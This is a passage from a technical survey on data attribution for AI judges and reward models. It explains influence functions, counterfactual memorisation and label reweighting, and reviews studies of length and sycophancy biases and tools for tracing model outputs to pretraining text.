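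Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, depended on the kind of question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the algorithm raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on everyday morality, but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two outcomes is more pleasant, the benchmark's test of utilitarian reasoning. Pretraining seems to make some moral distinctions much easier to elicit than others.

Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model without human labels. They used the algorithm to label 4,000 Norm Bank examples, trained a first reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples. The final reward model was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate, close to one trained on human labels. This judge's moral preferences came from a pretrained model and the wording of the task.

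Some of those preferences may not come from ordinary text, however. Norm Bank combines several older public datasets, including part of ETHICS, so the models could have trained on some of the same examples and their human labels. Memorised labels would still come from a model's training corpus, but they would be little evidence of the values it absorbed from ordinary writing. Testing the models on moral questions written after their release, much as Galatolo and Beloucif paired Llama 2 with a newer dataset, would distinguish memorised labels from absorbed values.

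Estimates of a pretrained model's bias also depend on how researchers elicit its judgements. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether models affirmed basic human rights for 213 groups, such as refugees or people with disabilities. When asked directly, the pretrained models failed in 12.0% of cases and the chat versions in 9.9%, so later training appears to help modestly. With coherence maximisation, the same pretrained models failed in 4.1% of cases, a lower rate than the chat versions.

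## Tracing verdicts back to training examples

Probes can show what a model represents, but not which training examples are responsible. Data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a particular example were left out of training. The surest method is to remove the example and retrain, but doing this for each example is impractical because a preference collection has tens of thousands of pairs and a pretraining corpus can have billions of documents. Researchers therefore estimate the effect or retrain on a few large subsets. For judges, they have done this only with preference labels.

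### Influence functions

An influence function estimates an example's effect without retraining. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. If one example z then gets a little extra weight ε, the best weights shift by approximately

change in θ = −ε × H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of that example's loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises when the weights move. Multiplying by the gradient of some quantity f, such as the reward gap between two answers, gives the effect on f:

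change in f = −ε × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and three training examples with losses ½(w − 1)², ½(w − 2)² and ½(w − 6)². The average loss is lowest at w = 3, where its second derivative is 1 and the third example's gradient is −3. The formula predicts that removing the third example changes w by −1, to 2. Retraining on the other two examples gives 1.5. If a long answer's lead in reward over a short one is 0.4w, the predicted fall in that lead is 0.4 and the true fall is 0.6. The estimate improves as the dataset grows, because each example then has less effect on the weights. Large networks add other sources of error, because H is too big to compute exactly and training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

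In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward models built on Llama-3-8B. Their f was the loss on a small validation set, so a training pair with a high score makes the reward model worse on the validation pairs. To create a known bias in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer in one version and 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer in another. The validation set for length contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short.

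A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. With other scoring methods, the figure was about 60%. The researchers also scored the original, unflipped data and asked people to check the 100 pairs that looked most harmful. The checkers judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 randomly chosen pairs.

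The validation set determines what counts as a bias. If its preferred answers are short, a label that favours a long answer tends to score badly even when the long answer is better. The checkers judged 38 of the 100 suspect labels correct. When Min and colleagues drew the validation pairs from a different dataset, the detection rate fell to 62%. The scores also compare labels only with one another. All the reward models began as the same Llama model, so the scores don't measure what Llama contributed.

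### Memorised labels and general rules

Counterfactual memorisation uses real retraining to measure how much a reward model's success on a pair depends on having trained on that pair:

memorisation = average probability of the right choice with the pair in training − the same average with the pair held out

Three invented pairs show how to read it.

| Pair | In training | Held out | Memorisation |
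|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The reward models get pair B right only if they have trained on it. Pairs A and C have the same memorisation score, even though the models usually get A right and C wrong, so researchers need to look at both averages as well as the difference between them.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) took two collections of preference pairs, PRISM and Community, and trained reward models from Llama-3.2-1B on 25 overlapping subsets of each. Each pair in a collection was in 20 subsets and left out of the other 5. They then tested which features of the answers and users predicted the reward models' success. Community has about 137,000 pairs from some 770 users.

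In PRISM, where 21 models wrote the answers, the best predictor of memorisation was which model had written each answer. The reward models had learned to favour some models' styles and had to memorise the cases where people chose an answer from a less favoured model. In Community, one model wrote all the answers to a prompt, so this cue was absent. The reward models there did much worse on held-out pairs from less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics and concluded that the reward models were memorising a trace of how the data were collected, but a real difference in what these users like would produce the same pattern.

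On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too much on length and compliance. They predicted people's preferences well when people had chosen the longer answer or the one that did what the user asked, but poorly when people had chosen a brief answer or a refusal, and they had to memorise those exceptions. But held-out accuracy fell when only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question, so the reward models apparently did not favour this form of sycophancy by default.

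A correct verdict on a held-out pair may still come from preference labels, because the reward model trained on tens of thousands of other labels. After many comparisons involving one chat model's answers, a reward model can recognise that model's style in a new pair. The preference for length on unseen pairs could likewise come from the other labels, from the way Llama represents long answers, or from both. Repeating the 25 runs with a second starting model would show which held-out verdicts depend on the starting model. The researchers repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model and reached the same conclusions, but a model from the same family is a weak test of the starting model's influence.

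### Reweighting labels by their estimated effect

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used attribution in the opposite direction. They chose the change they wanted in a reward model, then worked out how to weight each label to produce it. The reward model started from Gemma 2 9B Instruct and was trained on 74,508 Skywork pairs.

They defined the change with RM-Bench, which presents each answer in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in Hard comparisons the wrong answer does. The original reward model scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, so it relied heavily on style.

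To estimate each pair's effect, the researchers sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model, all close to the original. For each copy, they recorded the loss on every training pair and on each part of the benchmark. A pair's susceptibility is

susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

Suppose there are only two copies. In one, the pair's loss relative to the training average is 0.1 above its usual value, and the Hard loss is 1.2. In the other, the relative loss is 0.1 below its usual value, and the Hard loss is 1.0. The covariance is 0.01 and the susceptibility is −0.01, so giving this pair more weight should reduce the Hard loss. The susceptibility is closely related to an influence function, but it uses the variation among the sampled copies instead of the inverse Hessian.

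Wang and colleagues then solved for the smallest set of changes to the training pairs' weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the pairs that got negative weights, about 5% of the total. After retraining, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy, leaving the overall score almost unchanged.

Length differences account for only about 5% of the variance in the weights, so the reweighting is not simply a length penalty. The researchers also tested a reweighting based on length alone. The table shows accuracy from single training runs.

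| Training labels | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Reweighted by susceptibility | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Reweighted by length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length rule overcorrected, producing a reward model that favoured plainer answers and did much worse on RewardBench 2. However, the comparison is unfair to length because the rule was so strong. If a pair's preferred answer was longer than the rejected one by one standard deviation more than average, the rule gave the pair a weight of about −1.5, which reverses its label and counts it one and a half times. A straight-line fit to the susceptibility weights gives such a pair a weight of about 0.84. A milder length rule might have done much better, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune theirs.

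Their most convincing attribution explained a side effect of the method. On harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27. When they set those weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points, which confirmed that reducing the weight of these labels had caused most of the change in verdicts.

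The weights computed for Gemma 2 9B also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. So the effect of the same change in the labels depended strongly on the starting model. This is consistent with starting models linking style to quality in different ways, but the learning rates also differed and every starting model was instruction-tuned. Llama might have improved as much as the Gemma models if the weights had been computed for it.

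### Searching and scoring pretraining text

No published study appears to have traced a judge's verdict to pretraining text. Researchers have built tools for tracing other kinds of output, either by searching the training data for matching words or by estimating how much training examples influenced the output.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes an open tool that searches all the training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens, for word-for-word matches with a model's answer. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding the longest match is like looking up a word in a dictionary. A search takes about 4.5 seconds. The tool can miss a source if the wording has changed slightly, and *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that it struggled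 to find the source of longer code fragments with renamed variables.

A verdict is often a single letter or number, so a tool that searches training data for matching text has almost nothing to search for. Someone could search for phrases from the judge's written explanation, but the matches would concern its wording, not the preference behind the verdict. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

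Influence functions suit verdicts better, since f can be a reward gap or the log-odds of "A" over "B". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) credits Grosse and colleagues with extending influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) searched all 365 million passages in the training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model for influential examples. Open libraries such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) make these methods easier to use.

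Checking the estimates is harder. *STRIDE* (2026) compared predicted effects with measured ones using 256 subsets of the pretraining data, for models with up to 1.38 billion parameters. Predictions based on shared words correlated at less than 0.1 with the measured effects, so text that resembles an output may have had little to do with producing it. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that high influence scores can also mislead, because a document may score highly for sharing some feature with the query other than the one the researcher cares about.

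The closest work to tracing a judge's values concerns social reasoning. The Allen Institute's post *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used influence functions to trace a model's answers back to training documents. The answers were to benchmark questions, including some about everyday moral choices. They added up the documents' scores to see which kinds of text mattered. The questions did not ask the model to compare two answers, but a similar analysis could trace a judge's verdicts.

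*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum of the documents' scores is not the effect of the whole group. If two documents teach the same thing, removing either may change nothing, while removing both changes a lot. The paper discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small Pythia model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but damaged the model's general ability. Penalising about 2% of individual tokens during pretraining cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

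### Why verdicts are harder to trace than facts

Calculating a gradient for every document takes about as much computation as a full pass through the training data. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient to 256 kilobytes, but storing gradients of that size for the 3.2 billion documents behind an OLMo model would still take about 800 terabytes. Researchers often save effort by scoring only documents that resemble the query. This is reasonable for a question about fortune cookies, but it can miss text that led a model to associate detail with warmth, because that text need not resemble the answers a judge later compares. Outsiders cannot attempt the calculation on the real corpus for judges built on Llama, Gemma or Qwen because the developers have not released it.

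Preferences also probably come from many training examples that each contribute a little. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well attribution methods work in this situation. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents it had learned each fact from. When one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated it, fewer than 10% of them appeared in TRAK's top 50. EK-FAC, another common method, fell from 70% to 45% on the same measures.

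Standard methods struggle partly because they average over all of a document's tokens, although only a few state the fact. Those few can also have tiny gradients, because the usual loss multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its gradient. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. A preference for communion over agency words may be harder to trace this way, because there may be no small set of tokens that teaches it.

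A reward model presents a further difficulty, because its final layer no longer predicts tokens. The pretraining loss is therefore undefined for the finished model, and the ordinary influence formula does not apply to pretraining documents. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, get round this by estimating how a document shifted the pretrained weights, then how much of that shift carried over into the fine-tuned ones. To connect the two stages, they assume that fine-tuning minimises

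loss on the new data + (α/2) × squared distance from the pretrained weights

Their method found the sources of facts better than the single-stage formula did, though far from perfectly. They tested it on models of up to 3 billion parameters, none of them reward models.

Their assumption also implies how much of a change in the pretrained weights would survive fine-tuning. If pretraining had left the weights slightly further along a direction in which the fine-tuning loss has second derivative h, fine-tuning would keep a fraction α/(h + α) of the difference. If the labels don't affect that direction, h is zero and the whole difference survives, much like the unlabelled preference for warmth in the earlier toy example. If h is 1 and α is 0.0001, about one part in 10,000 survives.

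But Bao and colleagues add the α penalty after training, to make the calculation possible, and raising α from 0.0001 to 0.01 would make the surviving fraction in the last case about 100 times larger. Their published formula also omits the α in the numerator, which changes the size of every score but not the ranking of documents. Scores for pretraining documents are therefore not on the same scale as scores for preference labels, so we can't work out what share of a verdict comes from pretraining by adding up each set.

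Researchers could still use the ranking to choose what to test. In a small model with an open corpus, such as Pythia, they could find the kind of text with the highest estimated influence on a verdict and pretrain the model again without it. They could then train reward models from both versions on the same preference labels and see whether the verdict changes.
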